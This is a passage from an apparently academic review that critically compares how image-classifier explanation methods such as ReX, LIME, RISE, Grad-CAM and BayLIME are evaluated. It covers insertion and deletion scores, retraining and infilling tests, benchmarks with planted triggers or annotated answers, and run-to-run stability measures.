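| a, c, b, d | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |

Every other order gives one of these two results, depending on whether its first two pixels form a pair, so no order is best on both measures. Restoring pixels in the order a, b, c, d brings the label back early because the first two form a complete explanation, but masking those two leaves the other explanation intact. Masking in the order a, c, b, d breaks both pairs as quickly as possible, but restoring in that order completes neither pair until the third step.

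Chockler and colleagues are therefore right that a good sufficient set need not have a low deletion score. Their account of how other tools achieve low scores is less convincing. They write that, after the first explanation, the remaining deletions must be close to random and must destroy the information about other explanations. In the example, however, the order with the lower deletion score is no less informative. It takes one pixel from each pair, which is what someone would do if they knew both pairs and wanted to remove the label with the fewest changes.

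Insertion and deletion measure different things. For classifiers that never lose a label when more pixels become visible, the best insertion order starts with the smallest sufficient set, and the best deletion order starts with the smallest set that includes at least one pixel from every sufficient set. For the first four-pixel classifier, these sets are {a, b} and {a}, so one ranking can start with a and then b to suit both measures. With two interchangeable pairs, they are sets such as {a, b} and {a, c}, and no single ranking can start with both. Fong and colleagues avoid this conflict with separate versions of their method, one for preserving the label and one for removing it.

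Deletion scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same picture and classifier if the aim is to find what would remove the label. Comparing the starfish's score with the bison's is not useful, because their lowest achievable scores differ. Some papers, including Schinagl and colleagues', subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and use the difference to measure faithfulness. For the two pairs, this difference is zero for every order, so it cannot distinguish a ranking that starts with a complete explanation from one that doesn't.

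### Masked pictures are unlike photographs

The fact that an image can have several explanations does not account for all of the deletion results. GradientSHAP had the lowest deletion score in 11 of Chockler and colleagues' 12 combinations, even though its explanations were large and its insertion scores mediocre. If it had found one good explanation and ignored the others, its explanations would have been small.

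Kernel SHAP's results suggest another cause, a nearly random order. Its insertion and deletion scores differ by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations, as they would with a random order. Equal scores alone don't prove that the order is random, as the two pairs show, but Kernel SHAP also needed two thirds of the picture to restore the label on ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the method is a poor fit for images. A likelier reason is that it queries too few mutants by default for the number of features. Even so, on ResNet50 with ImageNet, this nearly random order had a deletion score of 0.26, better than LIME, ReX, RISE and Grad-CAM, which scored between 0.33 and 0.41. It also beat all four on two of the other three collections.

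If a random order beats four working methods, the test must be measuring something other than the importance of the masked pixels. The random order probably does well because scattered black dots damage the texture of the whole picture, while a compact black patch leaves the rest looking like a photograph. Chockler and colleagues describe the gradient methods' maps as diffuse, so these methods would benefit from the same effect. On ViT, Kernel SHAP had worse deletion scores than LIME, ReX and RISE, so the dots seem to disrupt some networks more than others.

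More generally, a network learns from photographs, and most masked pictures are unlike anything in its training data. A fall in confidence may mean that the masked pixels mattered, or only that the picture has become unfamiliar to the network. Insertion has a similar problem because it starts with a few visible pixels on an almost blank picture. Petsiuk and colleagues' warning that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon applies here too.

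No masking value is neutral, which adds to the uncertainty. For example, if the evidence is a black sheep, masking it with black changes it very little, so a correct map will get a poor deletion score. Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over black, the mean colour and a blur so that no single choice decides the outcome, but the average has no clear meaning if the three results disagree.

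The test protocol can reverse a ranking. MDA, a 2025 method, searches for the order of patches that gives the best scores for each picture. Its developers test on 5,000 pictures on which the classifier is confident, start insertion from a blurred picture and mask with black for deletion. Schinagl and colleagues ran several methods on ViT-B/16 under both this protocol and their own. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

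| Method | 50,000 pictures, three masking values | 5,000 pictures, MDA's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.638; 0.142 | 0.761; 0.196 |
| MDA | 0.611; 0.156 | 0.856; 0.232 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.554; 0.186 | 0.741; 0.222 |
| AHA | 0.611; 0.138 | 0.862; 0.147 |

TIS has a higher insertion score than MDA under one protocol and a much lower one under the other. On deletion, MDA does better than integrated gradients on the larger set of images but worse under MDA's own protocol. The protocols differ in both images and masking values, so we can't tell how much each affects the results. Because the rankings change between protocols, a lead of 0.03 or even 0.1 under one of them is weak evidence that a method is more faithful in general.

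### Retraining, filling in and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to address the problem. The test masks the top-ranked pixels in every picture in the dataset, trains a new network on the result and measures how far its accuracy falls. According to *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026), a larger fall means a more faithful explanation. Because the new network has seen masked pictures throughout training, their strangeness should no longer reduce its accuracy.

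However, ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one that the maps explain. It therefore measures how much the marked pixels contribute to what any network could learn from the data, not whether the maps are faithful to the original network. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset carried a source tag and a classifier relied only on the tag. A faithful map marks the tag, so ROAR masks it and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR then gives the faithful map a poor score because the dataset contains other evidence, even though the original classifier did not use it.

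The mask can also reveal the class. If the test covers the tag with a grey patch and horse pictures are the only ones with a patch in that corner, the new network can use the patch as the old one used the tag. A map that traces the outline of each object has the same problem, because the masked area keeps the object's shape. Accuracy then stays high even if all the useful pixels are gone. Carter and colleagues' networks, which trained on only 5% of the pixels, may have benefited from a similar leak.

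ROAD, which Rong and colleagues published in 2022, responds to this leak. It fills each masked region with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels and adds a little noise, so that the boundary of the mask is harder to see. It does not retrain the network, so it needs far less computation and tests the classifier being explained. In the horse example, ROAD would replace the tag with a blend of the grass around it. The original classifier would lose its evidence, and the faithful map would score well.

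ROAD reduces the problem but does not remove it. Interpolation works best for small gaps. If the test masks 80% of a photograph, the result is a smooth blur with a few sharp fragments, which is still nothing like a training picture. The filled region can also contain evidence about the class, for example when the colours around an animal suggest its habitat.

F-Fidelity (2025) combines the two approaches. It fine-tunes the classifier on pictures with random masks, so the masks contain no information about any explanation. During the test, it masks only a random selection of the highlighted pixels, which keeps the masked share within the range covered by fine-tuning. Its developers added increasing amounts of error to an explanation to create a series of maps whose correct order was known. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did.

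This check is valuable because it tests the measure itself. However, it shows only that F-Fidelity can distinguish an explanation from damaged versions of itself, which is easier than comparing two different methods. Fine-tuning also changes the network. Training on random masks encourages it to use several pieces of evidence where one was enough before, so a map that was faithful to the original network may be less faithful to the fine-tuned version. Someone with only black-box access cannot fine-tune the classifier.

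### How far the measures agree

If all these measures captured faithfulness, they would rank methods similarly. In Chockler and colleagues' results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, the rank correlation between size and insertion across the nine tools is 0.98, as expected given the connection between the two. The correlation between insertion and deletion is −0.48, so tools that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. It is −0.38 for ConvNeXt and 0.26 for ViT.

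In Schinagl and colleagues' results, by contrast, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion is 0.98 across the eight existing methods they tested on ViT-B/16. One likely reason is that most of these methods were designed for transformers and produce maps made of whole patches, so their masks have a similar texture. Agreement between insertion and deletion seems to depend on which methods are compared, and mixing scattered and compact maps makes it much worse.

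Measures that use the size of the scores, and not only their order, can disagree with insertion and deletion even for patch-based maps. Average drop, for example, multiplies the picture by the map, so that pixels with low scores become dark, and records how much the class probability falls. Two maps with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 rank four pixels identically and get the same insertion and deletion results, but the second darkens the middle two pixels much more. MDA came second among the eight methods on both insertion and deletion but second to last on average drop, with a fall of 49% compared with 11% for TIS.

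Schinagl and colleagues also tested four methods on the same 5,000 pictures with ROAD and with MAS, a variant of insertion and deletion that takes the size of the scores into account. MDA came first on MAS, ahead of AHA, TIS and ViT-CX. It came third on ROAD, behind AHA and TIS. ViT-CX was last on both.

Sakib and colleagues studied attribution for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of one to the whole picture. They set the top-ranked 20% of an object's pixels to the mean colour and measured how much the network's average confidence in the object fell. A method that masks grid regions one at a time did best on this deletion test. A version of Grad-CAM came first on insertion for both datasets, but Sakib and colleagues observe that insertion tends to favour broader maps, so they rely mainly on deletion and treat insertion as a supplementary diagnostic.

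This is the opposite of Chockler and colleagues' choice. In both papers, the preferred measure resembles what the proposed method computes. ReX's developers prefer insertion, and ReX searches for pixels that restore a label on a masked picture. Sakib and colleagues prefer deletion, and their method combines gradients with the effect of masking regions of the full picture. Each choice may be reasonable for its task, but a good score on the preferred measure isn't independent evidence that the method is more faithful.

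### Random controls

Other papers use masking tests to support a claim about a classifier. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to identify 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. They validated its Grad-CAM maps with faithfulness checks and by randomising the network's weights, and report that the maps confirm that the network relies on the bark and not the background. This matters because they took the photographs at a limited number of sites, so a network could learn to recognise the site instead of the species.

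A fall in confidence after masking the highlighted area is not enough to support a claim like this, because masking almost any large area of a photograph lowers confidence somewhat. The test needs a control that masks an equally large area chosen without looking at the map. If the trunk fills most of the frame, even a random area will be mainly bark, so masking the highlighted area has to lower confidence clearly more than masking the control area does. Masking only the background and checking that the prediction stays the same would also help, because this tests the claim directly and doesn't require a map.

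The control must also have a similar shape. Kernel SHAP's results on ResNet50 show that scattered pixels can lower confidence more than the compact regions that working methods select, so comparing a Grad-CAM map with random single pixels could make a good map look worse than chance. Conversely, a scattered map could look good next to a compact random patch even if it is no better than a random scatter. Shifting or rotating the original map keeps the size and texture of the mask and changes only its position. A map from another photograph is a stricter control, because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre and a borrowed map will often cover it. If the borrowed map scores as well as the real one, the score reflects where objects usually are and is no evidence that the explanation is specific to the picture.

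## Tests with a planted or annotated answer

Masking tests depend on how a classifier reacts to pictures unlike any in its training data, so their results are hard to interpret. Some researchers instead compare explanations with an answer they already have, which they get by planting a trigger in the classifier, pasting evidence into a picture, covering part of the picture, or asking people to outline the object. These tests are convincing only to the extent that there is good reason to believe the classifier uses the planted or outlined pixels.

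### Exact answers on tiny pictures

A 4 by 4 pixel image has only 65,536 possible masks, so a program can run the classifier on all of them and list every minimal sufficient set. That list is the exact answer under ReX's definition. Chockler and colleagues compared explanations from the 2021 version of the tool with these exact answers and report that the explanations were optimal in more than 96% of cases.

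The answer is about as certain as it can be, but the comparison only measures how well the search approximates its own definition. Tiny pictures are also an easy case, because two rounds of division into four narrow 16 pixels to one, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about eight rounds. The 2021 version's rule for stopping early on photographs also has no effect at this size, so the comparison did not test the tool's coarsest approximation.

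### Classifiers with a planted trigger

Anyone can confirm what a backdoor's trigger does by running the network on an image with and without the trigger, so there is little doubt about what causes the label.

Sun and colleagues applied DeepCover to a version of the face-recognition network VGG Face with a planted trigger, a square in the lower right corner of the picture. The top 8% of pixels in DeepCover's ranking had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6 with the trigger, and the IoU was at least 0.5 in 80% of the pictures. If the trigger also covers 8% of the picture, an IoU of 0.6 means that three quarters of the top-ranked pixels lie on it. A random 8% would have an IoU of about 0.04, so DeepCover clearly found the trigger.

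However, Sun and colleagues give no results for other tools on this network, and a trigger in a fixed position is easy to find. A method that always marked the lower right corner would score perfectly without running the classifier, and one that marked any conspicuous square might too. Running the tool on the same pictures with a clean copy of the network would rule this out, because a faithful map of the clean network should not mark the trigger.

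IoU is also higher when a tool marks the whole trigger, although the network may respond to only part of it. Sun and colleagues conclude from DeepCover's explanations that a small part of the trigger causes the label. If a quarter of the trigger is enough to cause the label, the correct minimal sufficient set has an IoU of only 0.25. The reported IoU of 0.6 therefore applies to DeepCover's ranking cut off at 8%, not to the smaller set the tool would present as its explanation.

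Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on 500 pictures with triggers, using two networks trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They had planted backdoors in the networks with two published attacks, BadNet and TrojanAttack. BayLIME's prior came from NeuralCleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. Instead of LIME's usual superpixels, they used squares of 1 by 1 pixel for one network and 2 by 2 for the other. They then highlighted just enough of the top-ranked squares to match the trigger's true size.

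| Network and measure | NeuralCleanse alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, IoU (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| TrojanAttack, IoU | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| BadNet, distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

The distance is the average gap between a highlighted square and the nearest part of the trigger, divided by the picture's diagonal.

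BayLIME's lead over LIME is small. If the highlighted region and the trigger have equal areas, LIME's IoU of 0.385 means they share about 56% of their pixels, and BayLIME's 0.406 means about 58%. For TrojanAttack, the shares are about 75% and 78%. The prior thus moved two or three of every hundred highlighted pixels onto the trigger. Zhao and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear whether the gain was consistent across images.

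The prior still helped on BadNet, even though NeuralCleanse's reconstruction missed the trigger completely. The reconstruction was close to the trigger, and BayLIME spreads the prior's importance over nearby pixels, so the prior favoured the right area and the results on the mutants narrowed it down. This is the clearest evidence that a slightly wrong prior can improve an explanation. NeuralCleanse alone has the best distance scores, but that measure ignores how much of the trigger a method finds, so a single highlighted pixel on the trigger would get a perfect distance of zero.

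The conditions favoured both LIME and BayLIME, since the small squares suited the triggers and a real user would not know the trigger's size. They especially favoured BayLIME, because NeuralCleanse looks for small patterns that force a label, and the networks contained such patterns. No comparable detector exists for the evidence in an ordinary photograph, where the classifier may rely on several large and partly redundant regions. A method that misses a trigger is probably unreliable, but a method's success in finding one is only weak evidence that it is reliable.

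### A red panda pasted into other pictures

Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark for ordinary networks. They pasted part of a picture of a red panda into randomly chosen pictures and kept 1,000 composites, or chimeras, that both MobileNet and VGG16 labelled "red panda". They reason that the explanation for this label must lie within the pasted pixels.

This is likely but not certain. The four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections returns its label when pixel a and at least one of b and c are visible. If a is the pasted patch and the other pixels are the original picture, adding a produces the label, but every minimal sufficient set also includes b or c. Similarly, a forest background could help a network recognise part of a panda. Sun and colleagues could rule this out by showing that the patch gets the label on a blank background. They call the patch an "explanation", which implies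 that it would pass this test, but they don't report such a test for the composites.

For each composite, they compared the pasted area with the top-ranked pixels, varying the share of pixels included from 1% to 100% of the picture. The table shows how often four tools reached three levels of IoU.

| Tool | IoU at least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCover | 76.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
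| Extremal perturbations | 70.7% | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| RISE | 55.8% | 42.9% | 25.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives DeepCover's 76.7% as its accuracy, but which tool does best depends on the IoU threshold. There is no particular reason to prefer 0.5 or 0.7. Two regions of equal area must share two thirds of their pixels to reach an IoU of 0.5, and 82% to reach 0.7. DeepCover finds roughly the right area most often, but RISE outlines the area more precisely when it finds it. RISE reached 0.7 on 46% of the composites where it reached 0.5, compared with 13% for DeepCover.

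With 1,000 composites, chance is unlikely to explain a lead of six percentage points. However, every composite contains a red panda, so the benchmark tests only one class of object, though on many backgrounds. DeepCover's lead over extremal perturbations might disappear if the object were a bicycle or a fish.

Sun and colleagues do not describe how they chose the patch, which also matters. In the rest of the paper, "explanation" means the kind of pixel set that DeepCover computes. If DeepCover selected the patch from the original panda picture, the benchmark partly measures whether each tool agrees with DeepCover. The patch would have the size and shape that DeepCover tends to produce, and smoother methods such as extremal perturbations would have trouble matching its outline. This objection does not apply if somebody cut out the patch by hand. Repeating the test with patches from several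 tools and from people would show how much the choice matters.

Grad-CAM's score of 0% on 1,000 composites is suspicious. Its maps are coarse, which could explain a low score, but even coarse maps can highlight the right spot, and some should overlap a compact patch well enough to reach 0.5. Grad-CAM also located objects well in other comparisons, including one with ReX. A problem with the set-up is more likely, such as the choice of network layer or the way the test enlarged the map. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) argues that a comparison is fair only if all methods explain the same layer, and reports that the apparent differences between some methods then vanished. Sun and colleagues treat the results, including the 0%, as support for the benchmark, but a result this extreme needs to be explained before it can count as support.

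The same pictures later served as a test of the causal method that became ReX. Chockler and colleagues measured the IoU between each explanation and the panda, and their tool came a very close third. They present this as evidence that the method is comparable to the best tools when nothing covers the object. The result is also useful to weigh against the group's other results, because their newest tool did not win on their own benchmark.

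### Pictures with planted obstructions

The "photobombing" pictures use the reverse design. Chockler and colleagues covered part of each ImageNet photograph with an obstruction, placed so that the classifier's label did not change. The obstruction should contribute little to the label, so a good explanation should exclude it.

An obstruction is a weaker planted answer than a trigger because it only identifies pixels that do not belong in the explanation. A tool could pass the test by marking a patch of irrelevant sky. The obstruction may also affect the classifier without changing its label, for instance by lowering the label's probability.

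In the 2021 paper, more than 60% of the causal tool's explanations did not touch the obstruction at all, which was 20% better than RISE, the next best tool. In the 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues report the average share of each explanation that lies outside the obstruction:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| LIME | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| RISE | 88% | 89% | 90% |
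| Grad-CAM | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Kernel SHAP | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Pixels chosen at random would probably score about 92% on this test. Kernel SHAP's order of pixels was close to random in the masking tests, so its constant 92% suggests that the obstructions cover about 8% of the picture. If so, LIME and RISE do slightly worse than chance on all three networks, and Grad-CAM does so on two. ReX is the only one of the five tools that clearly beats chance. On ResNet50, under 3% of an average ReX explanation lies on the obstruction, about a third of the 8% expected by chance.

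Chance may be too strict a standard for the other tools. If the obstructions usually sit on or near the object, a compact map centred on the object will hit them more often than randomly scattered pixels would. A better reference would be the same tool's map for the original, unobstructed photograph. If the tool marks the obstructed pixels less than it marked the same pixels in the original, it has responded to the change.

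The 2026 paper describes the obstructions as random colour patches in one place and as black in another. If they are black and the tool also masks with black, uncovering an obstructed pixel does not change the picture, so a minimal sufficient set excludes the obstruction whatever the classifier does. This probably does not explain much of ReX's advantage, because Chockler and colleagues tried masking colours from black to white in 2021 and the average overlap changed by less than 4%. However, they tested the earlier version of the tool on the earlier pictures.

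### Outlines and boxes drawn by people

Many photograph collections come with boxes or outlines people have drawn around the objects. Researchers often use these as the correct answers because they need no extra annotation. However, these annotations record where the object is, not what the classifier used.

Sun and colleagues compared the pixels in the box around each object with an equal number of top-ranked pixels, and DeepCover had a higher IoU than the other tools. Petsiuk and colleagues used a simpler measure, the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the object. They describe RISE as better than existing methods on insertion and deletion but only competitive on pointing, so the two kinds of test need not agree.

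Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each explanation lies inside the outline on two collections, VOC2012 and ECSSD. The table gives average percentages.

| Tool | VOC2012: ResNet50 | VOC2012: ViT | VOC2012: ConvNeXt | ECSSD: ResNet50 | ECSSD: ViT | ECSSD: ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 64 | 55 | 63 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Grad-CAM | 32 | 17 | 33 | 67 | 25 | 68 |
| LIME | 30 | 26 | 30 | 65 | 55 | 58 |
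| RISE | 29 | 24 | 29 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 16 | 17 | 17 | 24 | 25 | 25 |

On VOC2012, ReX has about twice the share of the next best tool in the table, but on ECSSD it does not lead with any network. The paper's claim that ReX does better on overlap with irrelevant parts of the picture is therefore too broad. The paper also understates LIME's lead on ECSSD with ViT, because its text gives 0.73 against 0.72, which seem to be the insertion scores. The overlap figures are 0.55 and 0.53.

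The results differ oddly between the collections. On ResNet50, the shares for Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE roughly double from VOC2012 to ECSSD, while ReX's falls slightly. Objects in ECSSD are larger, but judging by Kernel SHAP's figures, this raises the chance level only from about 17% to 25%. One possible cause is that VOC2012 photographs often contain several objects, so the result depends on which outlines the analysis counts for each tool. Chockler and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, and somebody should check it before relying on ReX's lead on VOC2012.

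They argue that ReX has an advantage in absolute terms that a percentage doesn't show. On ECSSD with ResNet50, ReX's explanations cover 4.2% of the picture on average and Grad-CAM's cover 8.4%. The part of the explanation outside the object covers about 1.6% of the picture for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM. The argument is correct, but the advantage comes from ReX's smaller explanations, which the size test already measures.

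A more basic problem is that scoring these explanations against an outline of the object measures their plausibility. Each explanation is a sufficient set, so the classifier gives it the label whether or not it lies on the object, and missing the object does not make it wrong. If a set consists of water beside a boat, that water is enough for the network to give the label. Chockler and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the outlines as what a person would find acceptable. In the same paper, they endorse the view that a good explanation should show what the model uses, even if this is not intuitive.

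### Tumours in brain scans

Outlines are more convincing as answers when only the object distinguishes the classes. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), which the 2025 workshop version of the ReX paper cites, relied on this to compare five tools on brain scans. The classifier, a ResNet50, decided whether a slice of an MRI scan showed a tumour. The scans came from 110 patients at five American institutions, and a radiologist had marked the tumours. Of the 1,370 slices with a tumour, the researchers used all but the 118 on which the classifier missed it. They left out slices without a tumour because an explanation for "no tumour" has no clear definition.

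They set the number of mutants to 2,000 where a tool allowed it and otherwise kept the default settings. For tools that produce only a heat map, they extracted a sufficient set in the usual way. Their main standard measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranks individual pairs of regions in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers. A Dice coefficient of 0.42 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.27.

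| Tool | Separate areas per explanation | Dice coefficient | Penalised Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The study introduces the penalised version, which averages the Dice coefficient with two other scores, one for how close the centres of the two regions are and one for how similar their areas are. If an explanation has several separate areas, each is scored separately and the tool receives the average. Stray specks therefore lower the score sharply. Suppose an explanation matches the tumour perfectly but also includes one tiny speck halfway to the farthest point of the picture. The tumour area scores 1 and the speck about 0.17, so the average is 0.58, although the ordinary Dice coefficient would still be almost 1. The measure therefore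 favours ReX, which rarely returns more than one or two areas. Blake and colleagues accept that clinicians need to validate the measure. ReX also ranks first on the ordinary Dice coefficient, so its lead does not depend on the new measure.

LIME did poorly partly because it divided each scan into about 40 superpixels, which were generally larger than the relevant anatomy and did not follow its outline. Mean-colour masking also contributed to the other tools' poor results. It changes little in a scan made of fairly even greys, just as it changes little in a patch of blue sky, so the mutants were too similar to each other.

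RISE failed because each of its mutants hid only about 10% of the scan, and 77% of them were still classified as "tumour". Blake and colleagues also used the same random seed, and therefore the same masks, for every scan. Those masks almost never covered the front of the head, so RISE's explanations often marked that region. New masks for each scan would at least have varied the errors, so RISE's low score partly reflects one unlucky set of masks.

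This case supports the balancing step in DeepCover's generator, which would have moved away from masks that hide so little. Blake and colleagues did not include DeepCover or BayLIME, so it is unknown whether this would have improved the explanations.

SHAP's results depended on how strongly it blurred the masked areas. A small trial found no single best setting, and some settings produced empty explanations. Grad-CAM often found the tumour but added small islands along the boundary between brain and skull. Some of ReX's explanations ended in a straight edge that cut through the tumour, because the version in the study searched with a square window and stopped once the window contained enough of the tumour to produce the label. Such an explanation is sufficient, but a clinician could mistake its edge for the tumour's.

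The tumour outline is a good answer only if the classifier relies on the tumour itself. Blake and colleagues argue that it had little else to rely on. A tumour can distort distant parts of the brain, but the network learned from single slices, each labelled according to whether it contained tumour tissue. Their own findings weaken this argument, because they report that the model treated eyeballs as signs of cancer and call it "overly generous" in what it accepts as a tumour. A faithful explanation of such a classifier may mark an eye, and the test counts that as an error. Blake and colleagues also suggest that Grad-CAM lost to ReX because Grad-CAM uses the network's internals, which makes it more sensitive to overfitting. If so, the test may have penalised Grad-CAM for showing the network's defects accurately.

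The study is good evidence that default settings developed on photographs can fail on scans. It is weaker evidence that ReX is the most faithful tool for scans, because the study covers one classifier and one dataset, and its team included ReX's developers.

### Benchmarks that control what the classifier can use

A more reliable design controls which regions of the input the classifier can use. In Rao's test, DiFull, some regions cannot influence the output, so any importance a method gives them is an error, regardless of what people might expect to see there.

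The four-pixel classifier shows how masking methods would fare under this design, because pixel d has no influence on it. SHAP, LIME with equal weights and ReX's definition all give d a score of zero, but RISE gives it 18% of the four pixels' total score, and most of DeepCover's repaired formulas also give it a positive score. A test that sums the scores in the disconnected region would therefore fail RISE and most versions of DeepCover, while a test that uses only the ranking would pass them, because both rank d last.

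DiFull identifies where the evidence cannot be, whereas *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) modifies a dataset so that a classifier has to use a particular feature. It reassigns the labels so that the original pictures no longer predict them well, then adds a visible change, such as a watermark, that does. With two classes and random new labels, a classifier that ignores the watermark would average about 50% accuracy on new pictures. If it reaches 95%, it must be using the watermark on at least about 90% of them. High accuracy therefore proves that the classifier uses the planted feature, which a human-drawn outline cannot do. Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in the attribution methods they tested, even with such a clear answer.

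*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, so the image has no masked hole. The classifier's outputs with and without each part give an estimate of that part's importance, and the benchmark compares explanations with these estimates. It covers 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

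This avoids the problem of choosing a masking value, but the answer still depends on how importance is defined. Removing one pixel at a time from the full four-pixel picture changes the label only when that pixel is a. By that standard b and c are as unimportant as d, although every minimal sufficient set contains one of them. A tool that returned {a, b} would lose marks for including b because its definition of importance differs from the benchmark's. Removing pixels in combination as well would show that b and c can replace each other.

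If a method misses a watermark that the classifier must rely on, there is little reason to trust it on photographs, where the evidence is less distinct. Success on these benchmarks is less informative about ordinary networks, because a network trained on modified labels or cartoon birds can use fewer kinds of evidence than one trained on ImageNet.

Rao, Zhou and colleagues, and *FunnyBirds* do not include DeepCover or BayLIME in their comparisons, and all the planted-answer results for the two tools come from the tools' own developers. Both tools are public, and Zhou and colleagues' design would suit them well. It would also allow a direct test of BayLIME's prior. An experimenter could supply one prior that points to the watermark and another that points elsewhere, then count how many mutants BayLIME needs to overcome the wrong prior.

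## Tests of stability and dependence on the trained weights

Researchers can compare a method's explanations with one another even when the classifier has no planted trigger, and most classifiers don't. They usually want the explanation to stay about the same when they rerun the method on the same picture, change the method's settings or alter the picture slightly, and to change completely when they replace the network's weights with random numbers.

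### Running the same method again

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. Suppose that k runs of a method each rank the same m features. Each feature's ranks add up to a total over the k runs, and Q is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12Q / (k² × (m³ − m))

W is 1 if all runs produce the same ranking. For unrelated rankings it averages 1/k, which is 0.005 for 200 runs.

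Zhao and colleagues give an example with three runs and four features. The top two features keep their ranks in every run, while the bottom two swap in one run. The rank totals are 3, 6, 11 and 10, so Q is 41 and W is 0.91. The swap hardly matters, because the bottom two features have coefficients of about 0.01 and the top one has about 0.2, but it lowers W as much as a swap between the top two would. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a measure that weights the variation in each feature's rank by the feature's importance. Its value here is 0.005, where 0 is perfect agreement. It stays at 0 if the ranking never changes, however much the coefficients vary.

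The BayLIME paper tested stability by explaining the same prediction 200 times with LIME and with several versions of BayLIME, using different numbers of mutants. LIME's explanations agreed very little with one another below about 200 mutants, and their agreement rose steadily after that. BayLIME's explanations agreed more than LIME's when it used an informative prior, and a stronger prior raised the agreement further. The main results come from tabular data on Boston house prices, but the pattern was the same for photographs labelled by InceptionV3.

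The test probably overstates the prior's benefit slightly. The prior came from earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. Those explanations are also random, but the prior stayed fixed for all 200 runs. Someone who built a prior from their own LIME runs would get a slightly different one, and W does not measure that variation.

With an informative prior, agreement can fall at first as the number of mutants grows, and then rise again. With no mutants, every run returns the prior and W is 1. A few mutants add random variation, and a large number average it out. The formula for a single superpixel shows where the variation peaks. If the kernel weight is 1 and the surrogate's errors have variance 1/α, the posterior mean varies between runs with variance

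αS / (λ + αS)²

where S is the number of mutants in which the superpixel is visible. This is largest when αS equals λ, so that the prior and the mutants have equal influence. For λ/α = 20, the peak is at about 40 mutants, and for λ/α = 200, the other ratio that Zhao and colleagues tested, it is at about 400. The lowest W may fall elsewhere, because W depends only on ranks. But somebody who chose the number of mutants by agreement alone might stop at ten, where the explanation consists mostly of the prior.

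Runs can disagree without any of them being wrong. The four-pixel classifier needs pixel a and at least one of b and c, so b and c matter equally. LIME ranks these two in random order, so W settles at 0.9 however many mutants it uses. For a classifier that instead needs either a and b together or c and d together, DeepCover might return {a, b} in one run and {c, d} in the next, and both answers would be correct even though they share no pixels.

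### Other remedies for LIME's instability

BayLIME makes LIME more stable by adding outside information. Other remedies change how LIME draws, weights or masks its mutants. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang proposed in 2021, keeps adding mutants until a statistical test indicates that a fresh sample would select the same features. This is the most straightforward remedy, but it needs more classifier runs, and a tie such as the one between b and c would make it continue to a preset limit.

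Tan and colleagues' GLIME fixes a serious problem with one LIME kernel by sampling mutants closer to the original picture. LIME's default kernel does not have this problem, so the improvement depends on which version of LIME is used.

SLICE, Bora and colleagues' 2024 method for images, masks superpixels with a blur adapted to each picture and drops those whose coefficients keep changing sign between runs. Dropping them is sensible if their effect is close to zero. However, in the two-pixel classifier that gives its label when both pixels are visible or both are masked, each coefficient is zero on average, so its sign is random. SLICE would probably drop both pixels, although masking either one alone changes the label.

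Besides BayLIME, Zhao and colleagues name two other remedies for LIME's inconsistency. DLIME replaces the random mutants with a deterministic procedure, and ALIME weights mutants using a network trained to compress the data. Each method's developers report more consistent explanations than LIME's. Zhao and colleagues did not compare BayLIME with the other two, arguing that a comparison would make no sense because those methods cannot use prior knowledge. This argument is unconvincing because all three methods rank features and can be compared on that basis. A fair test would give each the same number of classifier runs and compare both agreement and insertion scores. It would show whether a prior helps more than a better choice of mutants.

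### Changing the settings

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much explanations depend on LIME's kernel width. They drew 5,000 random pairs of widths, l₁ and l₂, from a plausible range and computed

‖h(l₁) − h(l₂)‖ / |l₁ − l₂|

for each pair, where h(l) is the list of coefficients at width l. A lower median means that the explanation depends less on the width. They used about 1,000 mutants per explanation to limit the effect of random sampling. BayLIME was clearly more robust than LIME when it had an informative prior, and about the same without one.

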